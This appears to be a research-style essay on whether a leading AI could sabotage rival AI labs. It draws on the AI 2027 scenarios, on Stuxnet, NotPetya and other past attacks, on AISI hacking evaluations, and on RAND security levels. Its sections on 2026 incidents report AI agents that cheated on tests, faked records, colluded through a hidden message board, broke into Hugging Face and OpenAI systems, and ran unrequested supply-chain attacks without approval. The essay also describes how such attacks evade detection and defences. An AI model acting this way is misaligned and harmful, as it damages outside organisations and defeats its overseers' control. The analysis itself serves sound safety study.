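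The author explains that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would each prefer to cooperate only until one could seize power alone. Their alliance lasts because neither gets that chance. He says that, given more time, they would eventually have taken over by exploiting whichever fields made attack easier than defence. If hacking were one of those fields, and one AI could use it to disable the other permanently, the same motives would lead to an attack instead of a deal.

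The attacks in the two stories differ mainly in how long their effects last.

| Story | Attacker | Target | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, before the split | China | OpenBrain | Theft of weights | DeepCent's lag shrinks |
| *AI 2027*, before the split | United States | DeepCent | Cyberattack | No serious immediate damage |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | United States | Five American companies | Legal powers | Their projects close |
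| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | United States | DeepCent | Large-scale cyberattacks by AI agents | Progress falls by 40% |
| AI Futures Project | Countries hosting Agent-4 | American AI projects | Cyberattack | The United States retaliates and narrowly regains its lead |
| AI Futures Project | United States | Countries hosting Agent-4 | Cyberattack | Temporary damage |
| AI Futures Project | Iran | Elaris data centre | Drone strike | Retaliation, then negotiation |

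Kokotajlo's team doesn't recommend either future. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its later *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what should happen instead. The United States and China make a verifiable deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of safety research. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen on a plan for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly. This is a proposal rather than a forecast, but such an agreement would remove part of the motive for sabotage and keep the world multipolar for longer.

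### Stories as evidence

A writer who fills in every step of a scenario can find out whether the steps fit together. These stories make it plausible that a frontrunner could be far better at hacking than its rival and still have to bargain with it, if the rival isolates its systems and repairs damage quickly. They aren't evidence of whether a real rival would manage this, because the writers chose how much damage each attack would do.

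A coherent story can still be unlikely. Suppose it has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Other sequences could lead to the same ending, so the ending can be more likely than the story. *AI 2027* says that its forecast is much less certain after 2026, and that AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than it describes. It compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. An AI might therefore find ways to attack a rival, or to defend against attacks, that the scenario doesn't anticipate.

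All the endings involve a jointly designed AI, but they are not independent forecasts, so their agreement doesn't show that a deal is the most likely outcome. In the AI Futures Project story, the author reused Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems. He doesn't know whether this reflects his lack of imagination or something about the world. He thought he could equally have written a version in which the deal collapsed and world war followed, and he chose the lasting deal largely because it was easier to work out.

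Kokotajlo thinks the sudden upheaval and treaty in that story are a bit too fast and too optimistic. He takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis and decide how to respond. He suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and "won everything", or that there might have been a third world war. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises. Players can think of moves that a lone writer would miss, and their choices are some evidence of how leaders might react to sabotage. But if the organisers decide how much damage a cyberattack does, the exercise can't show whether a real attack would disable a lab.

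## Past cyber sabotage and how fast the victims recovered

Real cases of cyber sabotage show how long the damage lasts, which scenario writers have to assume. Four are especially useful for judging an attack on an AI project. Stuxnet slowly wrecked machines, Shamoon and NotPetya erased files, and a ByteDance intern allegedly interfered with the training of AI models.

### Stuxnet and Iran's centrifuges

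Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It targeted Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium in thousands of fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Many security experts suspect that American and Israeli intelligence agencies built it. An early version was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). This version interfered with the equipment that controlled the centrifuges and hid the interference from the operators. This could have let the attackers damage many centrifuges without breaking enough at once to raise suspicion.

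Security companies identified the worm only in the summer of 2010, about two and a half years later. The industrial security consultant Ralph Langner (2013) reports in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that somebody had submitted a sample to a shared virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was.

Joby Warrick's *Washington Post* article *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* reports that Iran removed 900 to 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges from the plant between late 2009 and the spring of 2010 and brought in hundreds of replacements. United Nations inspectors watched this through cameras at the plant's doors. Diplomats told Warrick that Iran was determined to show no fall in production. In November 2010, Iran briefly stopped all uranium enrichment at the plant.

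Experts still disagree about how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear development. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Natanz Enrichment Complex* cites Obama administration officials who believed the delay was 18 months to two years, and Langner also estimates two years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) considers the evidence inconclusive and suggests that the attack may even have benefited Iran. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

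These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The stockpile kept growing, but Iran might have expanded the plant faster without the attack, and nobody can observe how much faster. Iran could replace the broken machines only because it had spares. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, said in Fox News's *Iran's Nuclear Facility Losing Power, Experts Say* that Iran probably couldn't get more of a special steel the centrifuges needed. A second loss of the same size might therefore have set Iran back much more than the first.

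### Shamoon and NotPetya

In August 2012, malicious software called Shamoon erased files on about 30,000 office computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. American officials suspected Iran. Employees noticed within hours because their computers stopped working, and the company disconnected its networks. Oil production continued because Aramco ran it on separate systems.

Aramco announced less than two weeks later that it had restored its main internal services. Chris Kubecka, a security consultant who helped the company rebuild, later told CNN that office staff had gone back to typewriters and fax machines, that Aramco had bought 50,000 hard drives, and that it took five months to bring a newly secured network fully online. Both accounts can be true, because a victim may resume its most important work in days and still need months to trust its computers again.

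NotPetya spread in June 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. It looked like ransomware, but paying didn't bring the files back. It spread far beyond Ukraine, and its victims included the drug company Merck, the delivery company TNT and the Danish shipping company Maersk.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take about six months. During those ten days, its staff handled about 80% of the usual cargo volume, mostly by hand. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

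Maersk was also lucky. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that it had backups of most of its servers but not of the machines that controlled who could use its network. These machines copied their data to one another, so Maersk had assumed it would never lose all of them at once. NotPetya wiped every one except a machine in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Employees carried its data to Britain by hand. That one copy was enough, but a more careful attacker might have looked for it.

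### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused a doctoral intern of tampering with code in June and July 2024 to disrupt AI model training. The intern was allegedly unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He repeatedly denied involvement, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Legal experts thought the sum reflected direct losses such as wasted computing power.

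Insurance Journal (2024) described the target as ByteDance's infrastructure for training large language models, but the company had already said that the incident did not affect its large language models or commercial projects, according to the South China Morning Post. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that ByteDance admitted significant disruption to one research project but said rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were grossly exaggerated.

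An intern's tampering with a ByteDance project is the closest case to an attack on an AI lab, but ByteDance hasn't said how long the project took to recover, and it had reason to play down the damage. If its account is right, the intern already had legitimate access and tampered with the project for weeks before the company dismissed him. An AI that a developer uses to write its code would have similar access, so a misaligned one could sabotage the developer's next model without breaking into anything.

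### What a lab could restore

Copies can replace only some parts of an AI project. The recovery times in this table are rough judgements, because there is no public record of an attacker erasing a frontier lab's work.

| Part | Can copies restore it? | Likely time to recover | Nearest guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if a clean copy survives | Days, or months if the lab has to retrain | Maersk |
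| Code and written methods | Yes | Days to weeks | Maersk |
| Training data | Mostly | Weeks | Saudi Aramco |
| Chips and servers | Only their software | Weeks, or many months if the machines are broken | Maersk, Natanz |
| Power and cooling | Only their control software | Hours, or six months and more if equipment is broken | Ukraine's power grid |
| Staff | No | Hacking leaves them in place | ByteDance |

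Weights are easy to back up. A model with 5 trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive that a lab could keep in a safe. But each extra copy could be stolen, so a lab that fears theft may keep fewer copies and become easier to sabotage. If it lost every copy, it would have to repeat the final training run, which can take months. It would not have to repeat most of the earlier failed experiments, as long as its code and notes survived.

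Engineers usually have copies of a project's code on several machines, so an attacker would struggle to erase it all. Secretly altered code is harder to deal with, because the lab has to find out which version is sound. Training data takes up much more space than weights, so a lab is less likely to keep a complete offline copy. The lab can collect public web pages again, but examples it paid experts to write may be slow and expensive to replace.

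Maersk's recovery suggests that even tens of thousands of machines can be restored within weeks if the attacker damaged only their software. Physically breaking machines is much harder to do remotely, though Stuxnet showed that it is possible with delicate equipment. Iran recovered quickly because it had a large stock of spare centrifuges, but a frontier lab has a strong incentive to use all its advanced chips and may have few spares.

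In December 2015, hackers switched off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, mostly by going to the substations and operating equipment by hand, but some control centres were still not fully working two months later. Recovery can take much longer when an attack destroys equipment. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked the security lead of a large AI data centre how long it would take to recover from a cheap physical strike on a key component. The security lead replied, "A year? Six months at least." Many such components are on back-order for several years, although Harris and Harris think a government could shorten the wait with special powers.

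An attack can also make researchers less effective. Albright told Warrick that Stuxnet had at least damaged the Iranians' confidence. A lab that suspects an insider may restrict everybody's access and slow its own work for months.

A lab can repair several parts at the same time, so the slowest repair usually determines the delay. If weights take three days, data takes three weeks and cooling equipment takes six months, the lab needs six months, though it could shorten this by renting computers elsewhere. An attacker who wants a delay of many months therefore probably has to break something physical and keep the victim from using someone else's data centre.

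### Sudden destruction and slow degradation

Langner estimated that destroying every running centrifuge at Natanz at once would have delayed Iran by no more than two years, the same delay he attributed to Stuxnet. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had about 5,000 more in stock. He also pointed to Pakistan, which lost 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

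Langner thinks the attackers chose slow damage because it could also make Iranian engineers, who couldn't tell why their machines kept failing, lose faith in their ability to run the plant. He notes that Pakistan took two years to start enriching uranium successfully, whereas Iran took more than ten. Most of that difference can't be due to Stuxnet, however, because Iran was having trouble with centrifuges long before 2007.

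Sabotage can do more damage if it stays hidden. Suppose a lab is 80 days into a 90-day training run and saves a copy of the partly trained model every day. An attacker erases everything on the network, but the saved copies are offline. If the lab needs ten days to rebuild, it loses about 11 days. Now suppose the attacker instead began corrupting the model on day 10, and the lab finds out on day 80. The lab has to return to the copy from day 10, so it loses 70 days plus the time it takes to find the fault.

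Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this kind of sabotage would be easy to hide, because training runs vary even when repeated and their results are hard to predict. A lab could blame a disappointing model on bad luck or a bad idea. It might then abandon a method that actually worked, and this loss could continue after the attacker had gone. But the lab can check by comparing a large run with smaller ones or training again from an earlier copy of the model, and it is more likely to do so when the result is very poor.

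Smaller faults are safer for the attacker, but the delays they cause add up slowly. If an attacker secretly slows a rival's research by 5%, the rival loses about 18 days a year, so a two-month loss would take more than three years of undetected access. Stuxnet is consistent with this trade-off. The worm was active for at least two and a half years, and even the higher estimates of the delay it caused are about two years.

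Reaching more targets also makes secrecy harder. Langner says Stuxnet infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide, probably because contractors at Natanz carried it to their other clients. The attackers had no technical way to call it off. An AI that spread a worm to reach every rival lab could lose control of it in the same way, and one victim's discovery would warn the others.

### Capturing a rival's computers

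A frontrunner that captured its rivals' computers could run its own AI on them. If it had 20% of the world's AI chips and captured another 20%, it would double its computing power.

Criminals already steal computing power on a small scale. In 2020, several European supercomputing centres went offline after intruders broke in, and a European research-computing security team linked the campaign to cryptocurrency mining. The security company Oligo reported in 2024 that attackers had spent at least seven months hijacking servers that ran Ray, a program for spreading AI work across many machines, and had also used them to mine cryptocurrency. Owners may therefore overlook intruders for months. But these intruders took whatever capacity they could find on poorly protected machines, and none had to take over a data centre whose owner needed nearly every chip.

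The attacker's gain would depend on how much computing power it risked taking. If it secretly used 30% of a rival's chips for 60 days, it would get the equivalent of 18 days of the rival's full computing power. The rival might blame faulty hardware at first, but its engineers would eventually investigate such a large shortfall. If the attacker took everything, the rival would notice at once.

The frontrunner would also have to put a copy of its own AI on machines it didn't own. If the owner discovered the intrusion, it might recover that copy and have the most advanced model in the world. The frontrunner could reduce this risk by using captured machines only for experiments or weaker models, though it would then gain less from them.

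The frontrunner might combine capture with slow degradation, taking part of its rivals' computing power and spoiling some of their results so that they concluded AI progress had stalled and spent less on it. It would have to deceive every serious competitor at once, because continued progress at any one lab would show the others that something was wrong.

A state that is behind would probably combine sabotage with theft. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might wait until an American lab was close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, secretly sabotage the lab's further work and finish the project at home. The sabotage would then need to delay the American lab only until Chinese companies had used the stolen work.

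### Differences from an attack on every AI lab

People carried out all four attacks, and people need time to study each target. Langner thinks the builders of Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of the plant, which they couldn't have obtained just by looking at its computers. AI agents might be able to study many targets at once in this way. But a defender with similar AI agents could find and repair damage faster than Maersk did.

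None of the attackers tried to stop every competitor in a field. NotPetya came closest in effect, hitting many organisations at once because they shared the same software, but most of its victims outside Ukraine were probably accidental. Maersk and Aramco could buy equipment and hire experts from companies that the attacks hadn't touched. If an attacker hit every frontier lab in the same week, the labs would all need the same scarce specialists and replacement parts, and their recovery could be much slower unless their governments stepped in.

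The victims also had some time to recover without interruption. Attackers used Shamoon in Saudi Arabia again in 2016, but only after four years, which was ample time to rebuild. A frontrunner trying to keep its lead could strike again within days, while its rivals were still restoring from backups.

The public record is also incomplete. The Hertie School's *Stuxnet revisited* describes an argument by Jon Lindsay, who studies cyber conflict, that secret operations, and Stuxnet especially, are hard to study because they are concealed. Attackers rarely announce failed attempts, which makes sabotage look more effective than it is. The record also omits victims who never discovered the cause of their problems, and they may have suffered the longest delays.

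## What AI agents have done in cyber tests and real intrusions

AI agents, models that can operate a computer and work through long tasks on their own, can now do much of the hacking that once needed people. Controlled tests measure how well they can take over a network. In 2026, agents also attacked several real organisations, including an AI company, without anyone telling them to.

### Taking over a simulated network

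The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated company networks and lets AI agents attack them. One network, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to do this. The first model to complete all the steps was Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

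AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulation focused on the systems that run industrial equipment.

| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Never |
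| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure these success rates precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. Scores were still rising when the attempts reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An attacker willing to spend more on computing would probably do better.

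An AI lab should be a harder target than either simulation. The simulated networks had no active defenders or security software, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. It was also given access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

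Alarms matter a great deal to an attacker that has to stop several rivals. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of taking over each of eight networks on any attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt at each network, it has a 1.7% chance of taking over all eight. With three attempts at each, its chance rises to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, for a single network and about 59% for all eight. An AI can retry on a simulated network, but a real lab that noticed the first attempt could close the way in.

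Newer models are stronger. OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, a "Critical" rating for cyber capability. A model can earn this rating by finding and exploiting unknown flaws on its own in hardened systems, which have extra protection against intruders, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. OpenAI reports that Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to gain full control of the machine. But independent evaluators found that Astra couldn't break into fully hardened targets in certain tests, according to Plushcap, a website that summarises technical articles. Full control of one hardened machine is also only a step towards disabling a lab that has thousands of them.

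The frontrunner may also not be far ahead in this skill. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI also found that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete was doubling every few months. If it doubled every four months, a gap of four to seven months would let closed models complete tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long. In Dean's estimates for *AI 2027*, even a fifty-fold advantage slowed the victim by only 40%. These measures differ, but the comparison suggests that a victim could download a fairly capable model to defend itself.

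### Reaching many targets with a worm

An attacker could try to hit every rival at once with a worm, as NotPetya hit many companies through software they had in common. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much AI could add to the danger from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The report was written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

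Halstead and Righetti think the hardest part of making such a worm is writing an "elite exploit", a program that can take control of widely used software remotely, without the victim clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency had developed some, and in April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published them. Within two months, attackers had used them in the worms NotPetya and WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage and WannaCry about $1 billion. WannaCry spread for only seven hours because its code contained an accidental off switch. Modest changes to either worm could have raised the damage to around $100 billion.

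They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering in each round. When respondents assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers working alone to write an elite exploit within three months, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Mythos Preview appeared, and Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative.

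These figures cover damage to the whole economy, so they are a poor guide to whether a worm could cripple a particular lab. Halstead and Righetti left out theft from companies, physical damage, and worms that change their own code. They also note that espionage and attacks on infrastructure require much broader skills than writing exploits. AI may therefore make widespread, untargeted damage easier before it makes targeted, lasting damage to a frontier lab possible.

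The frontrunner could also be a victim. The survey estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers work alone. If a quarter of them gained this ability, 2,500 to 25,000 more people could make such a worm, and none of them would have any reason to spare the leading lab. A frontrunner that kept the ability to itself would avoid this risk, but only until open-weight models caught up.

### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

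In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some of the safeguards its products use to limit hacking. It had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

The agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 of them used this message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that it never meant to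 release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents get onto the internet and set up the main message board |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online |
| 11 | Agents start running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | They gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines, but the leading coordinators stop running |
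| 13 | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to strange activity in its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI informs the public |

OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack is stronger evidence of what agents can do than AISI's simulations, because Hugging Face's systems were in daily use. However, it started with credentials that users had exposed, and a frontier lab's most important systems might not have such an easy way in.

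No person organised the agents. When one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced and shared it, and hundreds then abandoned other work to join in. Some specialised in one part of the attack, while others handed out jobs. But METR found conflicts and duplicated work, and most of the agents' projects didn't achieve their main aim.

METR's account has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many of these were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack, to read them. METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that the agent had been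 malicious and deceptive. A lab that relies on AI to investigate an attack by a similar AI will have the same problem.

### Finding the culprit

OpenAI connected the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after they ran their first commands on the company's servers. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, while investigating an alert of its own, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that it had found an address belonging to OpenAI in its own investigation.

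Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes weeks of warnings before the breach. Agents had been leaving messages for one another since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but on-call employees advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed the software store, and the next day OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board.

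This record makes it more plausible that an AI could attack a competitor without its own developer noticing at first. Hugging Face did notice, and locked the agents out two days after they began running commands. Finding out who was responsible took longer, though the two companies made it easier by comparing their findings. A government that suspected a foreign lab of sabotage couldn't count on such help, so it might have to decide whether to retaliate before it knew who was to blame.

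### What the agents damaged

The agents mostly copied things. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do, and was fairly cautious. Agents altered one private repository, but the change never reached the software that Hugging Face runs.

They could probably have done much more harm, since they had shown they could change Hugging Face's computing systems. The attack shows that AI agents can get deep into a company that other AI developers depend on, but not how long such a company would need to recover from sabotage.

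The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network, which makes this the known case closest to an AI disabling a frontier lab. On 19 July, they gained administrator control of a cloud system in that network. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the affected systems. It said the attack hadn't affected its products or its customers' data.

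OpenAI's response seems to have interrupted its work more than the damage did. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work that used the research model and closely related models, and two days later it stopped all training of that model and models derived from it. In August, it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). None of the agents had been trying to slow OpenAI down. The pause still gives some support to Delaney's suggestion that an attacker can set a project back by making its owner afraid to use a model, though a less careful lab might not have stopped.

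The attack on Hugging Face also slowed when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, including all eleven of the most important coordinators. This had little to do with Hugging Face's defences. METR thinks something outside the agents' control probably ended their runs, but doesn't know what. An AI that attacks from its developer's computers can lose all its agents if those computers stop, even when nobody is trying to stop the attack.

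### Why the agents joined in

The agents were trying to pass their tests. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be solved the way the instructions require, and agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They didn't submit those answers because they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how that scorer worked.

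As METR points out, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks just by submitting the answers they already had. An attack on a real company that involved hundreds of agents began with a false belief about a test. A wish to remove competitors, which Bostrom expected of an AI trying to protect itself and its goals, played no part. Hugging Face wasn't building anything that threatened the agents, so we can't tell from the incident what they would do to a rival whose work did threaten them.

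The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought the information would be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly took part. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. Others recruited for these experiments, pressing agents that had little time left.

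This loyalty could help a frontrunner, because copies of its AI might work together on an attack without much supervision. But if AI agents were also loyal to other companies' AI systems, the frontrunner's agents might refuse to harm a rival's models, or might warn them. The two AI systems in *AI 2027* make a deal for more selfish reasons, but the result would be similar.

The Hugging Face attack doesn't show which effect would be stronger. All the agents that helped one another were from OpenAI and working on the same kind of test, and most were copies of the same model. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which could explain their behaviour. None of the agents had to choose between OpenAI's interests and those of another company's AI.

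Many agents also tried to hide what they had done. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of the records, about 7%, though all of those it noticed were small experiments. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they wanted to deceive people. They also wrote down their plans in private reasoning that the investigators could later read. This openness gives little reassurance about an AI that hides its intentions in preparation for Bostrom's treacherous turn.

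### Other attacks that nobody ordered

A few weeks later, AISI disclosed that agents in its own tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, there were 19 such actions in 122 attempts and no known harm. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had told the agents to attack three simulated networks and listed some systems as out of bounds, but it had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking.

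In one case, an agent tried to insert hidden instructions into someone else's software project, then used a second false identity to vouch for the change. This is a *supply-chain attack*, in which an intruder reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on. Such an attack could reach rival labs through software they share. But these agents were trying to win a hacking contest, and the projects they interfered with were not competitors.

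Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own tests. In July, it disclosed that two of its Claude models and an internal one had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, which illustrates how such an attack spreads but is far from taking over a well-guarded lab.

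AISI then measured how often this happens in simulations, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking turned off. GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Socket reports that in independent evaluations, Astra created fake identities, and that it sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without receiving human approval.

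Even the lower rate is high for a developer that runs many agents. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten GPT-5.6 Sol agents completes such an attack is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. For Astra, it is about 97%. The simulations give agents unusual temptation and opportunity, so these percentages wouldn't apply to ordinary office work. They also don't measure any interest in stopping other AI projects. But an agent that breaks rules to finish a task might decide to sabotage competitors if its developer told it to make sure the company's model was the first to reach some goal and sabotage seemed the quickest way.

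The most serious of these incidents happened with safeguards switched off. METR thinks the safeguards OpenAI had disabled would probably have blocked many of the steps in the attack on Hugging Face, which is a good reason to expect fewer accidents from the models that companies sell. Safeguards offer much less protection against a developer or government that wants to attack a rival, because the attacker could turn them off.

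## How well frontier labs could withstand an attack

An attacker with a powerful AI still has to get past a lab's defences. In the autumn of 2026, outside researchers got into internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. An attack meant to stop a lab would have to go further, into the systems that train and store its models, and do damage that the lab couldn't quickly repair.

### RAND's five security levels

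The usual scale for judging a lab's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier labs, and lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are digital, such as exploiting an unknown software flaw or finding an exposed password. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's products or breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used most of the 38 methods on real targets.

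The experts scored how feasible each method was for five kinds of attacker. Eight methods were probably feasible for states but not for amateurs or criminals. RAND warned that many companies may have overlooked these eight, because a company worried only about criminals doesn't need to defend against them.

RAND defined each security level by the attacker it should stop. The resources in this table come from Dean, who summarised RAND's categories for *AI 2027*.

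| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million, several months and about ten professionals |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Up to $10 million, a year and about 100 people |
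| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years and about 1,000 people |

Among other measures, RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, it will get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% of the time and eight layers 0.4% of the time. These odds hold only if the layers are independent, so that no single flaw opens several of them.

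The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### Theft and sabotage need different defences

RAND studied only the theft of weights. Disabling a project means altering its models and data (an attack on their integrity) or keeping the lab from using them (an attack on their availability). RAND called integrity and availability important but left them out, along with methods such as poisoning a model's training data. A lab's security level is therefore only a rough guide to how well it would withstand sabotage.

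| Measure in RAND's report | Effect on theft | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt software updates, strong logins and few people with access | Makes it harder | Makes it harder |
| Vetting and monitoring of employees | Makes it harder | Makes it harder |
| Keeping weights on an isolated network | Makes it much harder | Makes it much harder |
| Backup and recovery tools (SL1) | None | Shortens recovery |
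| Frequent comparison of systems with a known good version (SL3) | Can expose an intruder | Can expose tampering |
| Encrypting stored weights | Makes stolen files useless without the key | Little, because an attacker can delete a file without reading it |
| Limiting how fast data can leave (SL4) | Makes it much slower | Little, because a harmful command is tiny |

The last row matters a great deal for large models. If a model takes up 10 terabytes and the lab lets only one gigabyte an hour leave the machines that hold it, a thief would need 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months, to copy it. But a saboteur who could send commands to those machines could start erasing it immediately.

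Some protections against theft even help saboteurs. At SL5, RAND recommends encryption keys that nobody can recover if they are lost, so a lab would lose its weights if an attacker destroyed every copy of the key. SL5 also puts security ahead of availability, for example by forbidding engineers to connect outside devices to an isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. This would keep some intruders out but also slow repairs after an attack.

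### What the labs claim

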